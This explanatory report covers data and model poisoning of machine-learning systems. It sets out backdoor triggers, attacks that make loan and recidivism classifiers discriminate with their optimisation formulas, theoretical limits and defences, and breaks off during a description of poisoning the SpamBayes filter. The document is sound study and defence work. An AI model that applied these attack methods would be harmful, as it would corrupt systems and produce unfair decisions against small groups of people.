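# Data poisoning and model poisoning: effects on the accuracy, fairness and cybersecurity of machine-learning systems

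## How attackers reach training data and models, and what they can damage

A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on the data used to train it. To build software that judges loan applications, for example, a bank gives a learning program thousands of past applications with their outcomes, and the program fits a rule to them. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train a model. Model poisoning is tampering with the model itself, with ready-made parts of it, or with the updates that change it during training. Either can make a system less accurate, make it less fair, or leave a hidden weakness for later use, and one attack can have several of these effects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the earliest known case to 2006, when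 researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, image classifiers, language software, and models of health and financial records.

### From raw data to a working model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. In supervised learning, a common way to build a classifier, each training example pairs an input with a label: a loan application, say, and the word "repaid" or "defaulted". The model makes its guesses, a loss function measures how wrong they are, and the training algorithm moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

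θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇ℓ

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss over a small batch of examples. The algorithm repeats this step many times. The formula updates the parameters in the same way whether an example is honest or malicious. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) expresses the attack as a change of objective. The developer means to minimise the loss on a dataset D, but an attacker can add malicious examples Dₚ without running the training, so that the developer minimises the loss on D and Dₚ together.

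Large language models and image generators go through more stages. A developer first pre-trains a general model on a huge body of text or images, mostly from the internet, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set. Other companies may fine-tune it again for their own purposes. After the model is deployed, many operators retrain it on data gathered in use. Different organisations often handle these stages, and an outsider can gain access at most of them.

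Scraped web pages give attackers the most opportunity to tamper with training data. Some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. OpenAI trained its early language model GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Jagielski and colleagues observed that a few Reddit accounts would have been enough to add pages to such a collection. Data that a company buys or collects from its users carries a similar risk, as do the example answers and preference ratings that large numbers of people write for fine-tuning.

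An attacker who controls the training labels can attach the wrong one to a genuine input. Often, though, someone else does the labelling. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing service, but antivirus software labels it. The attacker then has to craft the input so that the model learns the wrong pattern from it even when the label is correct, which is called clean-label poisoning. Planting a backdoor this way typically takes more poisoned examples than when the attacker can also change labels, but the attack is more realistic because it doesn't require control of the labels.

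Attackers can also bypass the dataset. Developers routinely download another organisation's model weights (the learned parameters) and build on them, and researchers have shown that malicious behaviour in such a model can survive the new owner's fine-tuning. In federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send only updates to a central server, a participant can send a harmful update. One compromised participant can bias the combined model, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), although Vassilev and colleagues report that lowering its overall accuracy usually requires compromising a large share of participants. Attackers can also target the training code. In one experiment described in the survey by Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker lowered a model's accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating only the random numbers used in training.

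Retraining gives attackers another chance to poison a model after its release. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Vassilev and colleagues list only a few such documented cases and consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. In each case they list, the system kept learning from material that strangers supplied.

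### Where the definitions part ways

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, while in model poisoning the attacker controls the model and its parameters, whether by sending malicious updates in federated learning or by supplying a tampered-with model to people who will build on it.

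The EU's AI Act uses narrower terms than NIST's taxonomy. Article 15(5), which sets cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems, ties data poisoning to "the training data set" and model poisoning to "pre-trained components used in training", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. A hospital that sends a corrupted update into a shared model has altered no pre-trained component, at least on an ordinary reading, and the central server holds no common data set for it to corrupt. Under NIST's taxonomy, that attack counts as model poisoning. The Act introduces its list with "shall include", so an attack that fits neither label does not automatically fall outside the article.

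The draft European standard meant to support that article, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), broadens both terms. Its definition of model poisoning covers the manipulation of parameters, architectures and training processes as well as pre-trained components. Its definition of data poisoning includes "data used during inference or retrieval processes". Inference is the model's ordinary operation after training, and retrieval is the step in which some systems look up documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. The German standards body DIN (2026) listed a public enquiry on the draft that ran until 15 July 2026. The September 2025 draft of a related standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), is closer to the older meaning. It limits data poisoning to malicious data in training datasets and has no entry for model poisoning.

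The disagreement matters most for systems that look up information. If someone plants a false document in a company's knowledge base and the company's chatbot repeats it, that is data poisoning under prEN 18282. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under indirect prompt injection, their term for attacks through outside material the model reads while in use. A company counting its poisoning incidents would get a different total under each definition.

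From here on, data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data developers use to train or fine-tune a model. Model poisoning means deliberately tampering with a model's parameters, its pre-trained components or the updates sent to it during training. These definitions are close to NIST's usage and exclude poisoned retrieval data, except where a law or standard includes it. Models can also go wrong simply because their training data is poor. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes that kind of decline, known as model collapse, from poisoning because poisoning requires an adversary with a strategy.

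### Availability attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors

Poisoning attacks differ in which inputs they are meant to make the model get wrong. Jagielski and colleagues describe each attack by two sets of inputs. The attacker wants the model to make errors on the first set but needs it to keep working on the second so that nobody notices. Errors on the first set are target damage, and errors on the second are collateral damage.

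An availability attack aims to make the model fail on as many inputs as possible. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) simulated a crude version with 8,000 images of handwritten digits. They gave a random 20% of the images a wrong label, and the accuracy of a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. The accuracy of a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. The share of the training material that the attacker controls, here 20%, is called the poisoning rate. Availability attacks tend to be easy to detect because the loss of accuracy shows up in ordinary performance monitoring.

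A targeted attack aims to affect chosen inputs or a chosen group and leave the rest unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues added 126 poisoned examples to an image classifier's training data and produced a 74% error rate on one cluster of similar images, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. In a face dataset, 29 poisoned examples raised the error on one subgroup by 50%. The attacker could only add examples, without seeing the training data or the finished model's parameters, but had a separate dataset of the same kind to practise on. Jagielski and colleagues, and later *Fragile Giants* (2024), place attacks on whole groups between targeted and availability attacks, while NIST's taxonomy treats them as targeted. This report follows NIST because the attacker's choice of group is what matters for fairness.

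A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, pattern or feature. In their second experiment, Khan and Abusaqer added a three-by-three-pixel white square to the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as zeros. The trained model then classified all or nearly all digits with the square as zeros. The attacker has to act twice, first to poison the training and again to put the trigger into an input after deployment. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need both kinds of access. By contrast, an attacker who poisons a loan model so that it wrongly refuses one group needs to act only once, because the group's ordinary applications cause the error.

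Some attacks happen at run time and don't touch training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a sound model misreads it. Researchers have used these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, to make image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes a backdoor in the training data that causes the same mistake. Evasion leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so removing the altered input ends the problem, but poisoning creates a fault in the parameters that remains until someone repairs or replaces the model. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a language model reads while working, is also a run-time attack.

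### What to measure

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. Clean accuracy is the same measure for ordinary test inputs that contain no trigger. Neither measure separates false positives from false negatives, so testers also count each kind of error. Suppose a loan model should approve all applicants who would repay and refuse all others, and a positive decision is an approval. Among applicants who would default, the false-positive rate is the share the model approves. Among those who would repay, the false-negative rate is the share it refuses, and the true-positive rate is the share it approves.

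Two common measures of fairness compare rates between groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference in the rate of favourable decisions, such as loan approvals, regardless of who would have repaid. The equalised odds gap is the difference in true-positive rates or in false-positive rates, which depend on who would have repaid.

For attacks with a specific goal, testers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended. Khan and Abusaqer computed it by stamping the white square onto test digits other than zero and counting how many the model then classified as zero. The rate is most informative when compared with how often an unpoisoned model gives the same answer to the same inputs.

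Cybersecurity has three properties of its own, which CEN-CENELEC take from an international standard. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity is "accuracy and completeness". Availability means that authorised users can reach and use a system on demand. This definition of availability does not match the everyday use of "availability attack" very well. A model ruined by wrong labels still answers every query, so it is unavailable only in the sense that nobody can rely on the answers. By the standard's definition, it has also lost its integrity. Poisoning can also compromise confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoned training data made it easier to infer facts about the rest of the dataset, such as what fraction of the records had a sensitive attribute.

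### How an average hides a group's loss

A hypothetical bank's loan model assesses 9,000 applicants from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority group, with 90% accuracy for each. An attacker poisons the training data so that accuracy for the minority group falls to 60%. The model still gets 8,100 majority cases right but only 600 minority cases, so its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

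Accuracy for the minority has fallen by 30 points, but average accuracy has fallen by only three, because the average falls by the group's loss multiplied by its share of the cases (30 × 0.1). If the bank had set an alarm for a five-point fall in overall accuracy, minority accuracy could drop to 40% before the alarm went off. For a group that made up 2% of applicants, the same 30-point loss would lower the average by 0.6 points, which a bank could easily attribute to chance or a change in the economy.

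Measuring accuracy separately for each group would expose this attack but would not show what kind of harm it does. Suppose half the applicants in each group would repay, and the unpoisoned model's errors are evenly divided between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Poisoning then adds 300 errors among the minority. If all 300 are refusals of people who would have repaid, the minority's approval rate falls from 50% to 20%, and the change shows up in both fairness measures. If half are wrongful refusals and half are wrongful approvals, the approval rate stays at 50% and the demographic parity gap is zero, even though the model has become much worse at judging minority applicants.

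| State of the loan model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true-positive rates | Gap in false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Poisoned, extra errors all wrongful refusals | 90% | 60% | 87% | 30 points | 60 points | 0 points |
| Poisoned, extra errors split evenly | 90% | 60% | 87% | 0 points | 30 points | 30 points |
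| Backdoor, tested without the trigger | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

The same poisoning method can harm some groups more than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites earlier tests on ten subgroups of UCI Adult, a standard dataset of personal records, in which the loss of accuracy differed between subgroups by as much as 44%. A bank that checked its model for one minority group and found no harm would still know little about the effect on other groups.

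The last row of the table describes the hardest case to deal with. Suppose the attacker has taught the model to approve any application that gives a certain made-up employer. No genuine applicant works there, so the name appears nowhere in the bank's test data. The model treats both groups as it did before, so breaking the results down by group shows no loss. In the white-square experiment, at a 5% poisoning rate, Khan and Abusaqer measured a clean accuracy of 90.10% for the poisoned logistic regression model, against 90.05% for the clean one, and an attack success rate of 98.6%. With clothing images and a 20% poisoning rate, however, one of their models lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy, enough to make an attentive tester suspicious. These are simple classifiers and small grey images, but the problem does not depend on size, because a test without the trigger cannot measure its effect, and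 at the outset only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

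## Decision systems poisoned to discriminate

Banks, courts and public agencies use classifiers trained on tables in which each row describes one person. Researchers studying poisoning attacks on these classifiers mostly use a few public tables. German Credit labels loan customers as good or bad risks. Adult, drawn from census records, shows whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and records whether police rearrested them within two years of release.

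Classifiers trained on these tables treat groups unequally before anyone attacks them. In *FR-Train*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained logistic regression on clean records, and the model gave one sex the positive prediction less than half as often as the other on COMPAS and about a third as often on Adult. Researchers call the ratio of the two rates disparate impact, and the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employers, sets the minimum at 0.8. An attacker can therefore widen a gap that already exists, and an operator who notices the change may blame biased historical data.

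### Finding the most harmful record

The attacker controls a few rows of the table, while the training algorithm sets the model's parameters. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote this situation as one optimisation inside another:

maximise over xₚ: A(D_val, θ*)

where θ* = the θ that minimises L(D_train ∪ {(xₚ, yₚ)}, θ)

The second line describes ordinary training, where D_train is the clean training data, (xₚ, yₚ) is a poisoned record with features xₚ and label yₚ, L is the training loss, and θ* is the set of parameters that minimises L. The first line describes the attacker's problem, where D_val is a separate set of clean records that the attacker holds and A measures how unfairly the trained model treats the people in it. The attacker fixes the label and searches for the features that make A largest, keeping each feature within the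 range found in real records. To plant many records, the attacker optimises them one at a time.

A has to change smoothly for the search to work, and a ratio of approval counts moves in jumps. Solans and colleagues replaced it with a sum of losses:

A = Σ ℓ(disadvantaged person, "favourable") + λ · Σ ℓ(advantaged person, "unfavourable")

Here ℓ is the loss on one record, and λ is the number of disadvantaged people in D_val divided by the number of advantaged people, which gives the groups equal weight. The attacker invents the labels in quotation marks, assigning the favourable decision to every disadvantaged person and the unfavourable one to every advantaged person. The attacker then looks for the poison that makes the model as wrong as possible on those labels, which pushes the model to refuse disadvantaged people and approve advantaged people.

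To improve a poisoned record, the attacker needs to know how A responds when xₚ moves, even though xₚ affects A only through retraining. At the end of training the gradient of L is zero. If xₚ moves slightly, the parameters have to shift by just enough to bring that gradient back to zero, and this condition gives the size of the shift. For a linear classifier the result is

∇ₓA = −(∇ₓ∇_θ L) · (∇²_θ L)⁻¹ · ∇_θ A

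The last factor, ∇_θ A, measures how the unfairness score changes with the parameters. The other two convert a change in the poisoned record into a change in the parameters. ∇²_θ L is the curvature of the training loss, and ∇ₓ∇_θ L measures how that loss's gradient changes with the record's features. The attacker moves xₚ a small step in the direction of ∇ₓA, pulls any out-of-range feature back inside its bounds, retrains the model, and repeats until A stops rising. A is nearly flat around a record that the model already classifies correctly, and a search that starts there may never begin to move, so Solans and colleagues recommend starting from a real record with its label flipped.

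Early versions of this method worked only for convex (bowl-shaped) training losses. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced a less resource-intensive way to compute the gradient that extends to neural networks. *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* (2023) adapted the two-level attack to pre-trained models that recode people's records to hide which group each person belongs to.

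Solans and colleagues tested their attack on 2,000 synthetic records and on COMPAS records for 6,167 people. In both cases the attack increased disparity and had a more modest effect on accuracy. On the synthetic data, it did more damage where the groups already differed more. On COMPAS, it increased the number of disadvantaged people who wrongly received the unfavourable prediction and the number of advantaged people who wrongly received the favourable one. A standard poisoning attack, built only to cause errors, changed the fairness measures much less.

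An attacker who cannot see the model or its training data can train a substitute on similar records and optimise the poison against the substitute. This also worked, but once the poisoned records passed about 20%, the results became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell far enough to expose the attack. Poison designed for logistic regression worked well against support vector machines, which also separate the classes with a boundary, and less well against decision trees and random forests.

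### Shifting the decision boundary

Logistic regression divides all possible records with a boundary, putting favourable decisions on one side and unfavourable ones on the other. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, proposed two ways to exploit it. In their influence attack, the attacker maximises

A = ℓ_acc + λ · (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ)

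The first term, ℓ_acc, is the model's ordinary loss on test records. The second is the covariance between people's group and their distance from the decision boundary. In it, N is the number of people, zᵢ marks person i's group, z̄ is the average of those marks, and d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the boundary, positive on the favourable side and negative on the other. The covariance grows as the advantaged group moves further into the favourable side and the disadvantaged group moves the other way, so maximising it ties the decision to the protected attribute. A larger λ (a different quantity from the λ of Solans and colleagues) gives unfairness more weight relative to errors in the attack.

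The anchoring attack needs no gradients and runs considerably faster. The attacker picks a real person from the advantaged group who has an unfavourable label, then adds records from the same group at or near the same point, but with the favourable label. The attacker does the reverse around people from the disadvantaged group who have favourable labels. Training then moves the decision boundary to fit the added records, so real people close to each target end up on the other side. The poisoned records must also stay within the range an anomaly detector accepts.

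Mehrabi and colleagues ran both attacks on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset for predicting cocaine use, with gender as the protected attribute. The influence attack widened the fairness gaps most. An older attack aimed at accuracy caused many errors but had little effect on fairness, as Solans and colleagues also found on COMPAS. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) presents a framework for attacking accuracy and fairness at once.

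### An attack that works on decision trees

Gradient-based attacks need a model whose loss changes smoothly, and a decision tree's loss does not. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) introduces the Proportional Fairness Attack, which does not have this requirement. It pushes the model towards predicting from group membership alone, giving everyone in the advantaged group a favourable outcome and everyone else an unfavourable one. A model that did so completely would have demographic parity and equalised odds gaps of 100 points, the maximum.

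Chan and Tong first proved that the idea works on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that scores each outcome by multiplying three factors: how common the outcome is, how common the person's group is among people with that outcome, and how common each of the person's other features is among them. The attacker adds records whose label always matches their group, keeps the two outcomes equally common, and fills in the other features at random. As more records are added, the first and third factors come to favour neither outcome, so the prediction depends only on the person's group. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of poisoned records.

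With a limited supply, the attacker chooses records more carefully:

1. Train a surrogate, a stand-in for the target model, on the clean data plus any poison added so far.
2. Find the people whose predictions do not yet follow their group: advantaged people with unfavourable predictions and disadvantaged people with favourable ones.
3. Estimate which group's records would widen the disparity more, and draw the next batch from that group. This is the proportional sampling in the attack's name.
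4. Copy those people's features, set each label to match the group, and add the copies to the training data.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Chan and Tong generated 100 candidate datasets this way for each setting and kept the one that scored best on held-out data. The score rose with disparity and fell with lost accuracy. They used 800 German Credit records, 1,500 from the drug table and 5,771 from COMPAS, with gender as the protected attribute, and attacked four kinds of model. One kind, nearest neighbours, classifies a person by the labels of the most similar people in the training data.

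They varied the budget, and their main table covers the largest one, a poisoning rate of 50%, with as many poisoned records as clean ones. Each cell below gives the changes in accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the equalised odds gap, in that order, all in points.

| Model attacked | German Credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0 / +27.3 / +45.3 | −40.5 / +77.6 / +82.5 | −41.9 / +77.6 / +77.5 |
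| Logistic regression | −23.5 / +78.2 / +82.8 | −24.4 / +78.7 / +83.4 | −28.1 / +76.8 / +77.0 |
| Decision tree | −21.5 / +63.7 / +76.5 | −20.5 / +57.5 / +72.9 | −30.6 / +77.5 / +77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −18.5 / +15.2 / +32.4 | −24.9 / +67.2 / +74.9 | −4.4 / +11.4 / +15.9 |

The equalised odds gap reached its maximum in four of the twelve settings. These increases are very large, but they do not match the abstract's description of "a small fraction" of poisoned data and preserved performance. An operator would notice a 20-point fall in accuracy without measuring fairness.

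The accuracy figures are also puzzling. By the paper's counts, a model that judged COMPAS records by group alone would be right about 51% of the time. To fall 42 points to that level, naive Bayes would have had to start at 93%, but Roh and colleagues measured about 67% for logistic regression on clean COMPAS data.

For comparison, Chan and Tong also ran the anchoring attacks of Mehrabi and colleagues. Random anchoring against logistic regression on COMPAS came closer to a hidden attack, lowering accuracy by 0.3 points while widening the demographic parity gap by 15.5 points and the equalised odds gap by 33.6. However, it still used a 50% poisoning rate. On decision trees, the anchoring attacks often narrowed the demographic parity gap, so the newer attack's main advance is that it works across different kinds of model.

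### Why a fairness constraint can help the attacker

All the models in that table were trained without a fairness safeguard. A developer worried about discrimination can add a constraint, so that the algorithm minimises its loss while keeping the gap between groups on the training data below a limit δ. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that such a constraint can make a model easier to poison.

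Suppose a lender has 10,000 training records, 200 of which belong to minority applicants who repaid. An attacker adds 200 records of minority applicants who are marked as having repaid, although everything else in the records suggests default. An unconstrained model can get all the additions wrong and lose only about 2% of its training accuracy, so they have little effect on it. Under an equalised odds constraint, getting them all wrong would mean an error rate of at least 50% among minority repayers, and the algorithm has to bring that rate close to the rate for majority repayers. It can approve people who look like defaulters or refuse majority applicants who would repay, and both make the model worse for real applicants.

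Chang and colleagues tested this on COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, adding one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. In the "chosen records" attack, the attacker could choose which genuine records to add but could not change their features or labels. For the strongest attack in each case, the table gives the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants on clean test data, in percentage points averaged over 100 runs.

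| Training data | No constraint | δ = 10 points | δ = 1 point | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| With randomly chosen records | 19 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| With records the attacker chose | 26 | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| With chosen records, some relabelled | 28 | 28 | 39 | 55 |

The fairness constraints worked on clean data. Under attack, the model with the strictest constraint ended up about twice as unfair as the unconstrained model, even though it still satisfied its constraint on the poisoned training data. Being able to change labels barely helped the attacker, so someone who can only influence which files enter the dataset could do most of this damage. With twice as much poisoned data, the constrained models were barely more accurate than always predicting the more common label.

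As the lender example would suggest, most of the poison fell in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer label. The unconstrained models got nearly all of the poisoned records wrong, while the constrained models with δ set at one point got about 20% of them right, and almost 40% at the higher dose. The white majority lost more accuracy than the minority under a constraint, but less without one.

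The experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. First, the attacker knew the clean training data, the type of model, its settings and its constraint. Second, Chang and colleagues moved the records of hard-to-classify people from the clean training and test data to the attacker's pool. They removed these records because accuracy on the full datasets was barely better than guessing. Real training data already contains such records, so adding a few more might have less effect than in the experiment.

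Roh and colleagues saw a similar but less uniform pattern when they flipped 10% of the labels on COMPAS. Accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.1% for plain logistic regression. They also tested three methods for training fair models. Accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.2% for one and from 68.0% to 57.0% for another, but stayed at 67.1% for the third, so the weakness depends on how the developer enforces fairness.

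### A limit on every learning algorithm

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that no algorithm can always prevent poisoned training data from producing a discriminatory system.

They assume two groups, a yes-or-no decision and a clean dataset drawn at random from the population. Each record is then marked at random with probability α, which is below one half, and the attacker may replace the marked records with anything. The attacker knows the algorithm, the population and all the other records, and has unlimited computing power. The learning algorithm receives only the corrupted dataset and has to choose a classifier from a given set.

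P₀ stands for the smaller group's share of the population. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that there are sets of classifiers for which, whatever algorithm the developer uses, some population and some attacker will produce the following result with probability at least one half: the chosen classifier is as accurate as any in the set, but its demographic parity gap exceeds that of another equally accurate classifier by at least

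min{α / (2P₀), 1}

More data does not help, because the bound does not depend on the size of the dataset. In a companion theorem the attacker also lowers accuracy, by about α when α is small compared with P₀, and the extra gap is at least min{α / (2P₀(1 − P₀)(1 − α)), 1}. With 1% of records corrupted, the formulas give these minimum increases:

| Smaller group's share | Extra gap, accuracy still the best possible | Extra gap, accuracy about one point lower |
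|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 5.6 points |
| 2% | 25 points | 25.8 points |
| 0.5% | 100 points | 100 points |

Small groups fare worse because the number of records an attacker can poison is set as a share of the whole dataset, while the gap between groups depends on rates within each group. In a table of 10,000 people, 1% is 100 records. Adding that many would enlarge a group of 5,000 by 2% but a group of 200 by 50%.

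The proof of the companion theorem constructs two populations that differ only in two rare types of person. In the first, type A belongs to the minority and deserves approval, while type B belongs to the majority and deserves refusal. In the second, the roles are reversed. The attacker inserts people of both types with the opposite group and label until the two corrupted datasets have the same distribution. An algorithm that sees only the corrupted data cannot tell which population it came from, so any classifier it chooses is wrong for one of them. The mistake affects few people, but it greatly changes the approval rate of a small group.

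These are constructed worst cases, and a lender's real data may be much easier to learn from. Some sets of classifiers also avoid the problem trivially because they include a rule that approves everyone, which has no demographic parity gap. Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that two natural algorithms come within a constant factor of the limit when data is plentiful, so the limit cannot be made much more severe for this kind of attacker. A developer therefore has some guarantee when α is small compared with every group's share.

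Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, replied that randomness removes part of the difficulty. In a small share of cases, their classifier uses a weighted coin toss instead of its own answer. For demographic parity, the accuracy lost to the attack is then at most proportional to α, the share of corrupted records, as it would be without a fairness constraint. For equal opportunity, which compares only true-positive rates, the loss can grow with √α. If 1% of records are corrupted, √α is 10%, but the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

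Randomness does not prevent the loss of accuracy under equalised odds. An attacker can push a small group's true-positive and false-positive rates to almost any values, and the constraint forces the larger group to match them. The loss of accuracy may therefore not shrink as α does, which is consistent with the severe damage Chang and colleagues measured under this constraint. The guarantees of Blum and colleagues concern only accuracy. Their classifier satisfies the fairness condition on the corrupted data, so it may still treat real applicants unequally.

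Some kinds of fairness may help a model resist poisoning. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that randomised predictors can halve the lowest error that deterministic ones can guarantee under this type of corruption. Blanc built them from predictors that satisfy multiaccuracy, a fairness condition requiring predictions to be right on average within each of many overlapping groups. The conflict that Chang and colleagues found applies to constraints that equalise error rates between groups, not to fairness in general.

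### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments use small datasets. Adding 10% to Chan and Tong's German Credit data takes 80 records, which one person could type in an afternoon. To add the same proportion to a lender's two million past loans, an attacker would need 200,000 false records. For large organisations, the more plausible attacker is an insider or data supplier who can alter records in bulk or decide which to include. Solans and colleagues give the example of a developer who samples the training data for a recidivism tool in a discriminatory way. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to profit from biased credit decisions or discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair.

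Most of these studies also give the attacker a great deal of knowledge. Chan and Tong's attacker has the full training table and uses a surrogate of the same kind as the model under attack. Chan and Tong leave tests of mismatched surrogates and of models trained to be fair for later work. The black-box tests by Solans and colleagues are more realistic, but even there the attacker has records from the same population. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies poisoning in a newer kind of model, large pre-trained models for tables, which can take labelled records as part of their input instead of being trained afresh on them.

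Whether an attack has succeeded can depend on the fairness measure used. When Chan and Tong ran random anchoring against naive Bayes on German Credit, the demographic parity gap shrank by 2.3 points while the equalised odds gap grew by 15.4. An auditor who checked only demographic parity would have recorded a slight improvement. Demographic parity is also a doubtful standard where the true rates differ between groups. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that this limitation is common in predicting reoffending. But an auditor who uses error rates instead has to trust the labels, and COMPAS labels record who was rearrested, which is not the same as who reoffended.

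### Checking against a small trusted dataset

Chan and Tong point out that their attack stays hidden only if nobody monitors fairness for the targeted group. The simplest defence is to measure several kinds of fairness gap for each group, using test records the attacker could not have altered. Trusted records can also help during training, which is the idea behind Roh and colleagues' FR-Train method.

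FR-Train trains a classifier together with two other networks. The first learns to predict a person's group from the classifier's prediction, and the second learns to distinguish training records, paired with the classifier's predictions, from trusted records, paired with their correct labels. The classifier is trained to make both networks fail, so its predictions come to reveal little about the group and to resemble the trusted labels. FR-Train also uses the second network's output to give suspicious training records less weight.

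FR-Train used a trusted set 5% the size of the training data. When 10% of the training labels were flipped, its accuracy on COMPAS fell only from 67.6% to 67.0%, and its disparate impact ratio stayed near 0.84. On Adult, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.9%. The accuracy of another fair-training method, which also uses competing networks but has no trusted data, fell from 76.7% to 56.3%. Cleaning the data before applying a fairness method did not work reliably, and one such combination reached only 52.9% accuracy on synthetic data.

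Roh and colleagues also tested FR-Train with a trusted set labelled by online workers. They paid the workers three cents an answer and averaged up to 11 answers for each record. The resulting labels were about as accurate as a trained logistic regression model, which was right 65.9% of the time on COMPAS and 80.4% on Adult. FR-Train still did almost as well with these labels as with the true ones. A trusted set therefore doesn't have to be flawless, as long as the attacker has no influence over it.

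Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem does not rule out this defence, because it assumes that the learning algorithm has access only to corrupted data. However, the label flips that Roh and colleagues tested were meant to reduce accuracy, although all of them fell within one group. An attack designed to maximise disparity, like that of Solans and colleagues or Chan and Tong, might be harder to stop. *Fairis* (2026) does test a defence against deliberate fairness poisoning, for models that several organisations train jointly. It reports a modest gain on German Credit but no visible narrowing of the fairness gap on a Taiwanese credit dataset.

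A trusted set of 300 records, about 5% of the COMPAS training data, would contain only six people from a group that makes up 2% of the population. That is too few to measure or correct the group's error rate, and according to the theorem, groups this small are at the greatest risk. A defender would have to heavily oversample small groups when collecting trusted records.

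## Spam and malware filters that learn from attackers' samples

Spammers and malware authors write much of the material that security filters learn from, so they can corrupt the training data without the inside access an attacker would usually need to corrupt a lender's loan records. Spam and malware keep changing, and a filter that never retrained would miss more of them over time. Operators therefore have to keep adding recent messages and files to the training data, including the attackers' own.

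Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, describe how files become training data for malware classifiers. Users upload files to a shared platform such as VirusTotal, which runs dozens of antivirus engines on each file and records their verdicts. Security companies acquire these files in bulk, use the verdicts as labels, and often add a smaller collection they have vetted themselves. Software converts each file into features, measured properties such as its size or the permissions it requests, and the company trains its classifier on these features. A good classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of files, far more than specialists can inspect.

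*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) assumes a company that chooses which incoming files to inspect by ranking them by how much they differ from its existing training data. Analysts examine the most unusual files, and the company adds those to the next training set. The company still has too much data to check every new training file for subtle changes.

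### Making a spam filter block legitimate mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. The attacker could send messages to the victim but could not label them. The filter's owner correctly labelled every attack message as spam, and the attack depended on those correct labels.

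SpamBayes gives each word w a raw spam score:

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and h(w) is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. SpamBayes adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen, then combines the most informative scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it marks a message as spam if the score is above 0.9, as legitimate if it is 0.15 or lower, and as "unsure" in between.

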